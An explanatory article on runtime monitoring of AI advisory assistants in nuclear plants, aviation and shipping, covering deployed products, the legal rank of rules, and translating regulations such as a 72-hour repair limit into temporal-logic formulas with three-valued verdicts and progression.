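# Monitoring AI assistants for compliance with rules and standards in safety-critical operations

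## AI assistants, safety-critical work and the rules that govern it

A safety-critical operation is work in which an error can lead to death, serious injury or major environmental damage. Examples include running a nuclear reactor, flying or repairing an airliner, and giving drugs in an intensive care unit. The people who do this work follow thousands of pages of rules and keep records to show that they did. In the last few years, some of them have begun to use AI assistants, which are AI systems that inform or advise a person, who then decides whether to act. An assistant may search a rulebook, suggest the cause of a fault or propose a time for a repair. A recommendation is any action, diagnosis or reading of a rule that an assistant proposes.

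Some of an assistant's recommendations will be wrong, and the person who receives them may be too busy to notice. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the assistant's behaviour against stated criteria during use but gives no advice itself. If a recommendation would break a rule, or if the assistant behaves unexpectedly, the monitor alerts a supervisor, who has the authority to accept the recommendation, reject it or stop the assistant's use.

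In an invented example, a plant has two pump trains, A and B. Each train is a pump with the valves, pipes and power supply it needs. The trains are redundant, meaning that either can do the whole job alone. If one train fails, the staff must restore it within 72 hours or shut the plant down. The two trains must never be out of service at the same time. An AI assistant proposes maintenance times for the trains, and a supervisor accepts or rejects each proposal.

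The monitor at this plant works from events. An event is one recorded step, such as train A failing, the assistant proposing to service train B on Thursday, the supervisor approving, or train A returning to service. The trace is the sequence of events the monitor has received so far, in time order. Order matters because proposing to service B is acceptable while A is running but a violation while A is out of service.

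A monitor can make two kinds of error. It can miss a real violation, for example by raising no alert when the assistant proposes taking B out of service while A is still dismantled. It can also raise a false alarm about an acceptable recommendation, for example by flagging work on B when A is back in service but nobody has logged its return. The miss could leave the plant with no working train, whereas the false alarm takes somebody a few minutes to resolve, at least the first time.

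### Testing before release, monitoring in use, audit afterwards

Testing before release measures how often an assistant errs in situations that the testers chose. In 2025 Atomic Canyon, a start-up that builds AI for nuclear plants, and the Idaho National Laboratory set out to write benchmarks for such tests. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*, the company gave itself six months to curate the data and define tasks and metrics, and planned to publish everything under open licences. In aviation, researchers can use a simulator to stage emergencies as often as they like without endangering anyone. In *LeRAAT*, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to the X-Plane flight simulator. The model combines live flight data and weather with passages from aircraft manuals and US Federal Aviation Administration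 directives, and recommends actions to the pilot.

Such tests measure an assistant's error rate. An assistant that answers 98 of 100 test questions correctly will still give wrong answers in service, and a supervisor cannot tell from the test score whether a particular proposal is wrong.

Auditors read the records after the event, establish who approved what, and can have a procedure or a product changed. Having the whole history makes many questions easier to answer. But if an auditor finds in April that both trains were out of service for three hours in January, the plant has already run the risk.

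Runtime monitoring takes place after the assistant makes a recommendation and before anyone acts on it, when a person can still refuse. The monitor has less evidence than an auditor because the trace is unfinished and some of the events that would determine compliance have not happened yet. It also has to work fast enough to avoid delaying the operation.

### What the assistants do at present

US nuclear plants have adopted AI assistants quickly for an industry with a reputation for caution. According to IEEE Spectrum, as summarised by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), nearly all of the 94 operating US reactors gained the means to use AI in their work processes in 2026, and most have started to use it.

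One of the products is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which Atomic Canyon built with three industry bodies and opened to their member plants in August 2026. It is meant to help plant staff get through very large collections of documents faster, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes a Knowledge Assistant, which answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry guidance and technical reports, and an Operating Experience Assistant, which finds records of similar past problems by meaning rather than by keyword and lets users ask questions about them. Atomic Canyon and Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained the search models on more than 53 million pages from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. Plants piloted NIVA for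 six months, and Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was an early adopter. Nuclear Engineering International reported that answers include in-text citations so that staff can open and check the cited records. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant and aims to pilot it before the end of the year.

Nuclearn, a company in Phoenix, automates a different job. Every nuclear plant must have a corrective action program, in which staff write up whatever they find wrong and somebody sees to it. The write-ups, which the industry calls condition reports, cover anything from a broken office chair to a leak or a broken pipe, as Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* explained. Experienced people spend tens of hours going through them, judging how serious each one is and deciding what to do. The work costs the industry hundreds of millions of dollars a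 year, and people make mistakes in it too. Nuclearn's first product, CAP AI, takes over the sorting. The company trains it separately for each customer, because the programs differ from plant to plant and a general model is not accurate enough. (Nuclearn's reach is hard to pin down: Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development* counts more than 65 reactors worldwide, and iXBT's summary has more than 65 American companies.)

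Jerrold Vincent, a co-founder of Nuclearn, told Latitude Media that a team of people used to do this job and that the platform can do it automatically. Software that works automatically hardly fits the definition of an assistant. If nobody reviews a report that the software has marked low priority, the software has made a decision rather than advised a person.

Neither product may operate a reactor, because a US regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(i), lets only licensed operators manipulate the controls. According to iXBT's summary, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making the decisions about reactor operation for the foreseeable future because the risks are high and regulation is strict.

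The aviation cases are at an earlier stage. FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, is a cockpit decision aid named after a checklist that flight crews already use: facts, options, risks, decision, execution, check. The software organises operational information, compares options and flags uncertainties. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which grades AI systems in levels up to "advanced automation", picked it as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition, according to AVweb, but this is not approval to fly. The company's investor brochure, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, claims validation in an A350 full flight simulator but reports no results from it. Kairós told AVweb that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" and that the software should make its reasoning traceable without taking operational decisions independently. The crew must therefore keep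 at least the decision and execution steps of the checklist.

Lufthansa Group has investigated an aircraft troubleshooting assistant that uses a large language model. The agenda of EASA's conference on AI (EASA, 2025) lists a talk on it by Martin Ricklin, Marcel Bauer and Urszula Szamotulska. EASA's account of the event describes the work as a case study under an Innovation Partnership Contract, in which the agency and a company explore a real application together, so it is research rather than an approved deployment. Computer & Automation reported that Lufthansa's IT subsidiary also offers an AI Maintenance Assistant that works with text, images and video, though this may be a different system. Under European maintenance rules, only authorised certifying staff may release an aircraft to service after a repair, so an assistant can suggest that a valve is faulty but may not release the aircraft.

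### Whether errors in nuclear paperwork are safety errors

A cockpit aid obviously needs monitoring. The need is less obvious for the nuclear tools, because they mostly produce text and their makers present them as help with administration. Nuclearn's founders told Appleyard, in *Working smarter in nuclear*, that they aim to free decision-makers from repetitive tasks and leave the decisions with them. On this view the tools are outside plant control, because their text doesn't operate equipment and a qualified person reads it before anything is done. An engineer who searches decades of records by keyword will also overlook things, and the engineers who remember where to look are retiring. A search tool that cites its sources could well make the plant safer.

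The same reasoning is now used in licensing, where a company must satisfy the regulator before it may build or run a plant. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, the US Department of Energy used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that takes a team four to six weeks. Nicholas Buggs, an official in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's information office, gave the usual reassurance that subject-matter experts are involved throughout and always validate the AI's output.

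Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, reject the premise that documents such as safety cases are just paperwork. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write it to find out whether that is true. They have to identify the hazards, compare designs and explain why the result is safe, and the document records that thinking. The underlying principle is that the people responsible for a risk should understand and control it. If a model drafts the argument, they may have the document without the understanding, which would be a loss even if every sentence were correct.

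Guerra and Khlaaf also expect language models to make some errors in text that looks compliant, such as a subtle omission or a misread dose limit. Even a small mistake can end up in the design or operation of a plant. They doubt that reviewers will catch these errors, because people show automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output over other sources of information, and even experts find it hard to spot a single flaw in fluent text. Checking thoroughly enough to offset the bias would probably take longer than writing the document by hand.

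The accuracy figures are the weakest part of the evidence. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2024 test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude, answering from memory, both got fewer than half of the factual questions right. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a tool that retrieves the document first has an easier task. The point about reviewers is less dated. Guerra and Khlaaf draw on two NASA researchers, Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who searched the literature on using language models for safety arguments and found no study of how automation affects the people who supervise the work. Their search therefore found no measurements to support either Buggs's reassurance, which depends on reviewers catching the errors, or the objection, which depends on reviewers missing them.

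Guerra and Khlaaf write about licensing documents, so only part of their argument applies to a search engine or a sorting tool. Filing a report about a chair does not require a deeper understanding of the reactor. But their point about consequences still applies. If CAP AI files a leak with minor problems like chairs, the repair is delayed. Nuclearn also does much more than file reports. A vendor's description on the review site G2 lists outage planning and "50.59 applicability screenings" among the tasks Nuclearn automates. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant may change its equipment or procedures without asking the NRC first if the change stays within set criteria. A screening determines which changes need a full evaluation against those criteria. If the screening is wrong, a change that needed the NRC's approval can go ahead without it.

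The claim that the tools are outside plant control is even weaker for Nuclearn's newer product, Equipment AI. Nuclearn (2026) announced in July that it combines sensor data with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help engineers diagnose alarms in real time, and that several plants already use it. The software does not operate equipment, but an engineer who accepts its mistaken diagnosis that an alarm is a nuisance may leave a failing pump alone, with the same effect on the pump as an error in a control system.

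The industry is right about the wiring, but Guerra and Khlaaf are right about the consequences, which are the better guide to what to monitor. The test is what would happen if a person accepted a recommendation that was wrong. By that test, a monitor should cover the priority that the software gives to a condition report, the result of a screening, a proposed maintenance time and the diagnosis of an alarm. It should also check that any rule the assistant cites exists, is in force and applies to this plant. The trace should include the supervisor's response, since an approval four seconds after a thirty-page document appeared is a sign that nobody read it. Somebody also has to sample the low-priority reports rather than exempt them to save effort, because the software's sorting determines which reports are treated as trivial.

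Guerra and Khlaaf's point about understanding still applies when a monitor checks documents against the rules, because the check cannot give engineers the knowledge they would have gained by writing the documents themselves. Plant managers who care about this have to address it earlier, when they decide which documents an assistant may draft.

### Which rules bind, and how strongly

The rules at a nuclear plant come from several sources and differ in legal force. In the United States, the highest is a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and revised in 1954 to let private companies into nuclear power. The NRC issues regulations under the Act, and these bind every plant of the kind they cover. For example, 10 CFR 50.34 specifies what the safety analysis in a licence application must contain. There are also licence conditions, which each bind a single plant. The technical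 specifications attached to each US reactor's operating licence limit how long equipment may be out of service, and the 72-hour limit at the invented plant is a rule of this type.

A consensus standard is a document that a committee of engineers agrees on, such as the boiler and pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. It becomes legally binding only when a regulation or licence adopts it, as NRC regulations do with parts of that code. Site procedures, which the plant writes itself, have the lowest rank and the most detail, and technicians have them in hand during the job. Despite their low rank, they are mandatory for safety-related work under NRC regulations, so a technician who skips a step may also put the plant in breach of a regulation.

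Guidance is separate from this ranking. An NRC regulatory guide describes one method the NRC will accept for meeting a regulation, and a plant may propose another. Most of the sources that Atomic Canyon names for NIVA's Knowledge Assistant are of this kind: regulatory guides, NRC technical reports, and guidance and standards from industry bodies. An assistant that draws on them can quote a page accurately and still mislead by presenting one acceptable method as a requirement. Presenting a requirement as advice is worse. A monitor therefore needs each rule's rank as well as its content.

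Countries also differ in how much their regulations rely on numerical limits. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, regulation in the United Kingdom sets high-level goals, and operators must show in a safety case that they meet them. One of the British regulator's principles is that the operator must demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards on the site. A program cannot check a trace against that principle, and the limits it can check are in the plant's own lower-level documents.

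A rule's rank also determines who may set it aside. A plant can revise its own procedure through its own approval process, but changing a licence condition requires the NRC's consent. In an emergency, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) allow a plant to depart from its licence if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and there is no apparent permitted action that would protect people equally well. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure. A monitor that blocked every departure from the 72-hour rule would interfere with a decision the law leaves to that operator. The monitor should instead report the departure and name the rule.

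## Turning a regulation into a rule a machine can check

Before a program can check compliance with a paragraph of a licence, someone must turn the paragraph into a formal rule, which is a requirement written in a logic with exact meaning, so that the same events always produce the same answer. Deciding what the regulation means, starting with what it means for advice to comply, usually takes longer than writing the logic.

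### When a recommendation complies

Technical specifications govern equipment and the people who run it. An assistant's proposal to service train B changes nothing until somebody follows it, so on a literal reading no proposal could break the 72-hour rule. The monitor therefore has to check the state that would result if the supervisor agreed. It adds the events the recommendation would cause to the trace so far, and counts the recommendation as compliant if the longer trace satisfies the rules.

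The added events are a forecast. Suppose train A is out of service on Monday and scheduled to return by Wednesday evening, and the assistant proposes to service train B on Thursday. The proposal complies if A returns on time, so the monitor can conditionally approve it, but it should check again on Thursday before anyone isolates B.

Checking the resulting state will catch a non-compliant proposal, such as servicing B while A is disassembled, but it will miss a bad reason given for a compliant one. Suppose the assistant proposes servicing B after A is back in service and wrongly adds that the specification allows seven days for a repair. The work breaks no rule, but the supervisor may rely on the seven-day figure in the next outage. The monitor should therefore compare the citation with the rule's current text and report a misquotation separately from a forbidden action.

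Omissions are harder to find. If the assistant drafts the steps for returning B to service and leaves out the required test run, every step it lists may be acceptable. The monitor can detect the omission only if a rule states which steps must appear, and only after the assistant presents the list as complete or the deadline for the missing step passes.

### From text to formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues encoded German motorway law in four steps. They extracted the provisions from statutes and court decisions, restated each one precisely in ordinary language, identified the true-or-false statements the formula would need, and then wrote the formula. The restatement lets lawyers check the interpretation without knowing formal logic. A plant can follow the same procedure if it also establishes who owes each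 duty and has an expert test the formula on cases.

The invented plant's rule is "restore a failed train within 72 hours or shut down". An engineer first collects every provision that affects this rule. The time limit is in the technical specifications, the definition of a working train may be in another chapter, and a federal regulation permits departing from the licence in an emergency.

The next step is to define the terms, several of which are ambiguous. A train could count as failed from the moment it broke or from the moment somebody noticed. "Restore" could mean that the pump runs again or that it has passed a test. The staff might have to finish shutting down by hour 72, or only start then.

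The engineer then writes down who must do what and by when. Here the duty falls on the plant and its staff, because the assistant has no obligations to the regulator. If the plant forbids the assistant to propose work that would put the plant in breach, that is the plant's own rule, and the monitor should record it as a site rule. The engineer also adds the exceptions. For instance, this rule does not apply while the reactor is already shut down for refuelling.

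The engineer needs to express time in the formula, so she writes it in temporal logic, which adds a few time operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a version in which "always p" means that p holds now and at every later step, and "eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later step. "p until q" means that q holds at some point and p holds at every step before it.

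One of their examples is that if a valid invoice arrives, somebody must eventually pay it. Payment months later still complies, so a monitor can never call the rule broken while payment remains possible. A safety deadline needs a time limit. Metric temporal logic provides one by attaching an interval to each operator, and Maierhofer and colleagues chose it for that reason. With an arrow for "if ... then", a first draft of the plant's two rules is:

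`always( A_out → eventually[0,72h]( A_in or shutdown ) )`

`always( not( A_out and B_out ) )`

The first formula needs a twin for train B. The assistant's proposals need a rule of their own, and the simplest is `always( propose_B → not A_out )`. A maintenance planner would reject it, because it flags Monday's proposal to service B on Thursday even if A will be back on Wednesday. Two formulas work better, one for the plan and one for the moment when work begins:

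`always( propose_B(start,end) → A_available(start,end) )`

`always( begin_B → not A_out )`

Here `A_available` means that the schedule shows train A in service for the whole period.

The last step is to give an expert some cases and compare the expert's answers with the formula's results. The table shows this comparison for the draft 72-hour rule at a plant that follows the NRC's standard wording. Except where noted, train A fails at 08:00 on Monday, somebody notices at once and the reactor keeps running.

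| Case | Expert | Draft formula |
|---|---|---|
| A returns on Wednesday at 20:00 | Complies | Complies |
| A returns on Friday at 10:00 | Violation | Violation |
| Staff notice the failure at 14:00 on Monday, and A returns on Thursday at 10:00 | Complies, because the clock started at 14:00 | Violation |
| Operators start shutting down on Thursday at 08:00, and A returns at 10:00 before they finish | Complies | Violation |
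| A runs for ten minutes on Thursday at 07:00 and stops with the same fault, and the reactor is still running on Friday | Violation, because the repair had not worked | Complies, because the clock restarted |

The draft is a faithful translation of the sentence, and it gets three of the five cases wrong.

### The form of the real specifications

The NRC publishes standard technical specifications for the main US reactor designs, and each plant adapts them to its own licence. These specifications are already closer to formal logic than most legal text. A typical entry is a table with a condition, the action it requires and a completion time. One section defines how AND and OR connect the conditions and actions, and another defines how to count completion times.

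The entry for component cooling water at Westinghouse plants, a system with two trains, resembles the invented rule. If one train is inoperable, staff have 72 hours to restore it, counted from discovery. If they do not, they have six more hours to bring the reactor to hot standby, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot. If the train comes back during those six hours, they may stop shutting down. The corrected formula for this part of the rule is:

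`always( A_found_out → eventually[0,78h]( A_restored or hot_standby ) )`

`A_found_out` marks when the discovery occurs, and `A_restored` becomes true only when the train meets the specification's definition of operable. The number 78 is not in the specification, so the engineer has to record its source.

The invented plant's other rule, that both trains must never be out at once, is less like the real specifications. Both trains can fail through nobody's fault, and the staff would then have no way to comply. The standard specifications instead require them to begin preparing to shut down within an hour and reach hot standby within seven, unless they restore a train first. Under a separate commentary, called the bases, the plant should look for an alternative if deliberately taking equipment out of service would leave its redundant partner inoperable as well.

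The engineer should therefore split the "never" into two rules. When equipment fails, the formula should require the plant to reach hot standby or return a train to service within seven hours. The outright ban should apply to actions that people choose or an assistant proposes. Otherwise the monitor would report a violation whenever a second pump broke, and supervisors would learn that nobody caused some of the violations it reports.

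### Rules of the road and the sea

Researchers have published complete worked examples for road traffic and shipping. The systems in these examples steer vehicles rather than advise people, but the problem of translating regulations into checkable rules is the same. Liability was an early motive. Rizaldi and Althoff argued in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* that a car proven always to satisfy the traffic rules could not be held responsible for a collision, and they encoded part of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic in a proof-checking system.

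Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich then turned to German law, which is more specific. For motorways, Maierhofer and colleagues encoded nine rules, covering safe distance, unnecessary braking, speed, traffic flow, stopping, overtaking on the right, reversing and U-turns, the emergency lane and vehicles joining from a ramp. Under the safe-distance rule, a vehicle must at all times keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle cut in during the last three seconds. The exception, meant for drivers whose gap disappears because somebody else cuts in, uses the past-time operator "once", which is true if something happened at least once within the interval.

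Researchers tested eight of the rules on recordings, each a few seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63 per cent of vehicles kept a safe distance, 78 per cent kept to the speed limit and 37 per cent obeyed all eight rules. Either German drivers often break the law or the formulas are stricter than the law is in practice, and the recordings cannot show which. Every vehicle complied with three of the rules because none stopped, reversed or sat in a traffic jam. Those three results show that the formulas do not raise alarms at random, but not that they would catch a real offence.

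*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022), a later study of junctions, dealt with that gap by adding hand-made scenarios with known answers, such as a car that runs a red light. It encoded five rules, on stop signs, traffic lights, right before left, priority and left turns, with legal advice from a university research centre. It left out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and signals from police officers. About 10 per cent of vehicles in the real recordings broke the stop rule, mostly by rolling slowly through or stopping on the line or just past it. About 18 per cent of simulated vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. A supervisor might not want an alert for every such violation.

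At sea, the equivalent law is the Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS), which has 38 rules. *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2021) encodes all or part of nine of them, for motor vessels in good visibility on the open sea. If two ships are on crossing courses and might collide, the ship that has the other on its right must give way. In the paper's formula, if the encounter lasts a minute, that ship must turn at least 20 degrees to the right within two minutes of the encounter's start. The other ship must not turn until the encounter is over, a requirement that suits the temporal logic operator "until".

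Krasowski and Althoff found the rule on last-minute manoeuvres too dependent on weather, traffic and obstacles to encode. They also found the regulations sometimes unclear when three ships meet, and they left the order of precedence between types of vessel for later. In position records from about 1,300 vessels off the US coast, 98 per cent obeyed every encoded rule. This is reassuring about seamanship, but most of these records were an easy test for the formulas because ships on the open sea can easily stay far apart.

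None of these studies reports how often the result of applying a formula to recorded traffic matched the assessment of a judge or an experienced navigator. A plant would need that figure before relying on its own formulas.

### Language models as translators

Translating a whole rulebook by hand is slow, while a language model can produce a formula in seconds. Researchers have been building tools for this, such as TR2MTL (2024), which turns traffic rules into metric temporal logic and is cited in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving. Alamdari and colleagues also expect engineers to use language models to translate many rules. In their experiments, however, they wrote the formulas by hand for two text-based games and compiled them automatically for a delivery-planning problem whose requirements were already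 in a formal planning language. They report how well language models check behaviour against rules, but not how often the models make errors when translating a rule.

A plant therefore has no established error rate and would have to measure one on its own rules. Comparing each formula with a reference translation of the same sentence would miss some errors. The first draft of the 72-hour rule would get full marks on that test, because all its mistakes came from definitions elsewhere. Testing the formula on an expert's cases finds those mistakes, whether a person or a model wrote the formula.

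Templates could reduce the risk. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses three give-way rules, for crossing, overtaking and head-on encounters, that share one structure and differ mainly in their parameter values. Many entries in technical specifications are similarly uniform. If engineers write and test a template once, a model only has to fill in the equipment, the condition and the hours. A reviewer can then compare those with the printed table. The model could still pick the wrong template or overlook an exception in another chapter.

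### Words that call for judgement

British safety law requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, this has meant taking a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. No event in a trace shows whether an employer has met this test.

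One way to encode a vague term is to replace it with a number. The COLREGS require a "safe speed", which depends on visibility, traffic and other factors. Krasowski and Althoff define it as any speed from 0 to 20 metres per second, with the upper limit based on typical engines. That limit is about 39 knots, so most ships would comply even at full speed. This is defensible because they assume clear weather and light traffic, but the formula would be useless in fog.

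In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) lower the limit as visibility falls, traffic increases or the shore gets closer. This is nearer to what the rule means, but somebody has to choose how much each factor counts, and according to the paper the right values depend on the ship and the place.

The other way is to check the process around the judgement. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) similarly breaks the broad duties in the European Union's AI law into items that an assessor can verify. For example, one check for "human oversight" is whether an operator can take control at any time. For "reasonably practicable", a monitor can check that a risk assessment exists, covers the proposed job and has an authorised signature from before the work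 started. It can also enforce any fixed limit, such as a maximum radiation dose. It should then report that the paperwork is in order, not that the whole requirement is met, and leave a person to decide whether the risk is low enough.

### Rules that conflict

Two rules can each be clear and still conflict. Pedersen and colleagues simulated a ship with one vessel approaching head-on and another crossing from its left. The head-on rule required the ship to turn right, while the crossing rule required it to hold its course and speed. Their formulas scored compliance from −1 to 1, with negative scores for violations. When the ship simply turned right, it passed too close to the crossing vessel and scored −1 on the duty to hold course. When it made a full circle before turning right, every score was positive, although some were barely above zero.

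Another solution is to rank the rules by priority. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), Krasowski and Althoff's later paper, puts a new emergency rule first, the three give-way rules next and the duty to hold course last. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formalised traffic rules in advance so that a program can search for pairs that conflict.

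The search would also be useful at a plant. Suppose train B is due for its monthly test, which takes it out of service, while train A is under repair. One rule requires the test today and another forbids it. The specifications already resolve this, because they generally allow an extra quarter of the interval, partly for days when other maintenance is in the way. An engineer who encoded the monthly limit without the extension would introduce a conflict that is not in the specifications. If a real conflict remains, the monitor should show the supervisor both rules and their ranks so that the supervisor, not the software, decides which one to break.

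### Permission to break the rules

Emergency clauses differ in how much of them a program can check. With 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), the clause for US nuclear plants, a monitor cannot judge whether the public needed immediate protection. But the senior operator's approval must come before the action, and the plant must notify the NRC within an hour of a departure from its technical specifications, so the monitor can check both:

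`always( departure → once senior_operator_approval )`

`always( departure → eventually[0,1h] NRC_notified )`

The engineer has to tie each approval to a particular departure, because otherwise an approval given for an earlier departure would satisfy the first formula. With these formulas, the monitor can report an approved departure as a departure and an unapproved one as a violation. If an assistant recommends a step outside the licence, the monitor should check that the recommendation labels the step as a departure. Otherwise the senior operator could approve it without knowing that the emergency clause was needed.

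14 CFR 91.3(b) allows pilots much more. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from any general operating rule as far as the emergency requires. The pilot needs no prior approval and must file a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration asks for one. A radio call declaring an emergency is good evidence of one, but the permission does not depend on the call. A cockpit monitor can name the rule that a recommendation would break, but should let the pilot judge whether the emergency justifies breaking it.

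Rule 2 of COLREGS also permits departures from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. Pedersen and colleagues encode it as a requirement that the safety zones around two ships never overlap. This tests whether the ships stayed apart, but not whether danger justified breaking another rule, so a captain could pass after an unnecessary departure or fail after a justified one.

### Who chose the interpretation

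Lawmakers often leave terms open on purpose. Maierhofer and colleagues note that traffic rules are imprecise partly because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. An engineer who replaces an open term with a number makes a decision that the lawmaker left to others. The supervisor sees only "violation" on the monitor and may mistake the engineer's interpretation for the regulator's.

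COLREGS give no angle for a head-on approach, and the angle chosen for a monitor can change what each ship must do. Krasowski and Althoff used 5 degrees either side of the bow, while Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, used 10 in a monitor that they tried on model vessels. Another ship seven degrees to the left, on a nearly opposite course, can count as head-on under the wider angle, so that both ships must turn, but as crossing under the narrower one, so that one of them must hold its course.

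The motorway formula involves a similar choice. The safe distance is the follower's braking distance, minus the leader's, plus the distance the follower covers during its reaction time, which Maierhofer and colleagues set at 0.3 seconds. With their values, two cars travelling at 108 kilometres per hour need a gap of about 11 metres. A reaction time of one second, closer to a human driver's, would increase the gap to about 32 metres.

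Defenders of formalisation reply that people who apply an unclear rule also choose an interpretation, and usually leave no record of it. A formula records the choice where others can find it. Krasowski and Althoff state in a footnote that the regulations specify no angle, and list the value they chose with their other parameters. Pedersen and colleagues pointed out that the 2024 priority order may breach Rule 13(d), under which an overtaking ship must keep clear until it is well past, even if the angle between the ships changes. Their own formulas can be examined in the same way. One gave a ship that made a full circle a perfect 1 on the duty to hold its course, perhaps because the formula allows a manoeuvre once the other ship is close.

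The reply holds for reviewers, who can read formulas and have the time, but it doesn't help a supervisor responding to an alert. The monitor should show the supervisor its interpretation along with the result, for example "72 hours counted from discovery at 14:00 on Monday". A plant's licensing staff should also approve each parameter that the regulation does not supply, as they would any other interpretation of the plant's licence.

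### When the rule changes

A correct formula becomes wrong when somebody amends the rule. Some US plants have licence amendments that let staff calculate a longer repair time, up to 30 days, from the plant's current level of risk. At such a plant, a monitor with a fixed 72-hour limit would raise false alarms. If the NRC shortened a limit, the old formula would miss violations.

Each formula needs a record of the provision and edition it came from, the dates it applies, its parameters and the person who approved it. The monitor should select the version in force at the time of the event, because an auditor who examines a January outage in April needs the rule that applied in January. Some outages will start before a rule change and end after it, and the engineer has to check the amendment to see which limit applies to a train that was already out.

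After an amendment, the engineer can run the expert's old cases on the new formula and look at every answer that changed. The expert confirms the changes that the amendment should cause. A change that nobody can trace to the amendment probably means the new formula has a mistake.

The assistant needs the same update. If the monitor has the new edition but the assistant still searches the old one, the assistant will keep citing limits that no longer apply, and the monitor will correctly flag each one until somebody replaces the assistant's documents.

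## Checking a rule over a sequence of events

An expert tests a formula on completed cases, so each one either complies or does not. A monitor at a working plant receives events one at a time and has to give a result before the outcome is known.

Some checks avoid this problem by judging each step on its own. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) counts a trace as compliant if every step passes, meaning that the action is permitted, the subject is within the system's scope, and the safety and governance rules hold at that moment. This would catch someone isolating train B while A is out, if the step's record includes A's status. It is less suited to catching a missed deadline, because an hour in which nobody acts looks harmless on its own. An engineer could add a timer to each record, but that would mean building a monitor by hand for each rule.

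### Three verdicts

Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart proposed a more general method in 2006, which Alamdari and colleagues adopt for language models. It checks the rule *φ* against every infinite continuation *σ* of the trace *u*. The verdict is "satisfied" if *uσ* makes *φ* true for every *σ*, "violated" if *uσ* makes *φ* false for every *σ*, and "undetermined so far" if some continuations would satisfy the rule and others would break it.

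The first two verdicts are final, since no later event can change them. The third, undetermined, covers very different situations. A rule is undetermined both an hour after the pump fails, when a crew is already at work, and an hour before the deadline, when the pump is in pieces. A supervisor therefore needs to see the time remaining as well as the verdict.

"Every continuation" also includes ones that could never happen in practice. Suppose the repair takes ten hours, nobody has started it, and the deadline is five minutes away. The plant can no longer comply, but the verdict is still undetermined because the logic contains no facts about how long repairs take. The monitor can warn earlier only if someone supplies those facts.

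### Rules that no finite trace can settle

The ban on having both trains out at once can be broken in a single hour, but no finite trace can prove that the plant will always obey it. One event can satisfy a rule that something must eventually happen, but no finite trace can prove that the rule has been broken, because the event could still happen later.

A monitor can never reach a verdict on the rule that every valid invoice must eventually be paid. An unpaid invoice may still be paid later, and even if the accounts are clear today, a new invoice may arrive tomorrow and never be paid.

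If the rule sets a 30-day deadline for payment, the monitor can report a violation as soon as an invoice is 30 days old and unpaid. It still cannot report that the plant has permanently satisfied the rule unless somebody also limits the period that "always" covers, for example to the time between two refuellings.

The monitor also needs a clock. If it runs only when a new event arrives, a deadline can expire during a quiet weekend and the monitor will not report it until the next event arrives on Monday. The simplest fix is to add a regular clock tick to the trace as an event.

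### Rewriting the rule after each event

A program cannot try every continuation, because there are infinitely many. Progression avoids the search by rewriting the formula after each event into what must still hold. The rewriting follows a few rules:

- A plain statement, such as `A_out`, becomes true or false, depending on the event.
- `next p` becomes `p`.
- `always p` requires `p` now and leaves `always p` for the rest of the trace.
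- `eventually p` becomes true if `p` holds now. Otherwise `eventually p` remains.
- `p until q` becomes true if `q` holds now. Otherwise `p` must hold now, and `p until q` remains.

The program rewrites each part of an "and", "or" or "not" formula separately. The verdict is "satisfied" if the whole formula reduces to true and "violated" if it reduces to false. Otherwise, the verdict is "undetermined", and what remains is the residual formula.

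Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that somebody must pick something up and later put it down, `eventually( pickup and next eventually putdown )`. After the pickup, the formula simplifies to `eventually putdown`, because only the putdown remains to be done.

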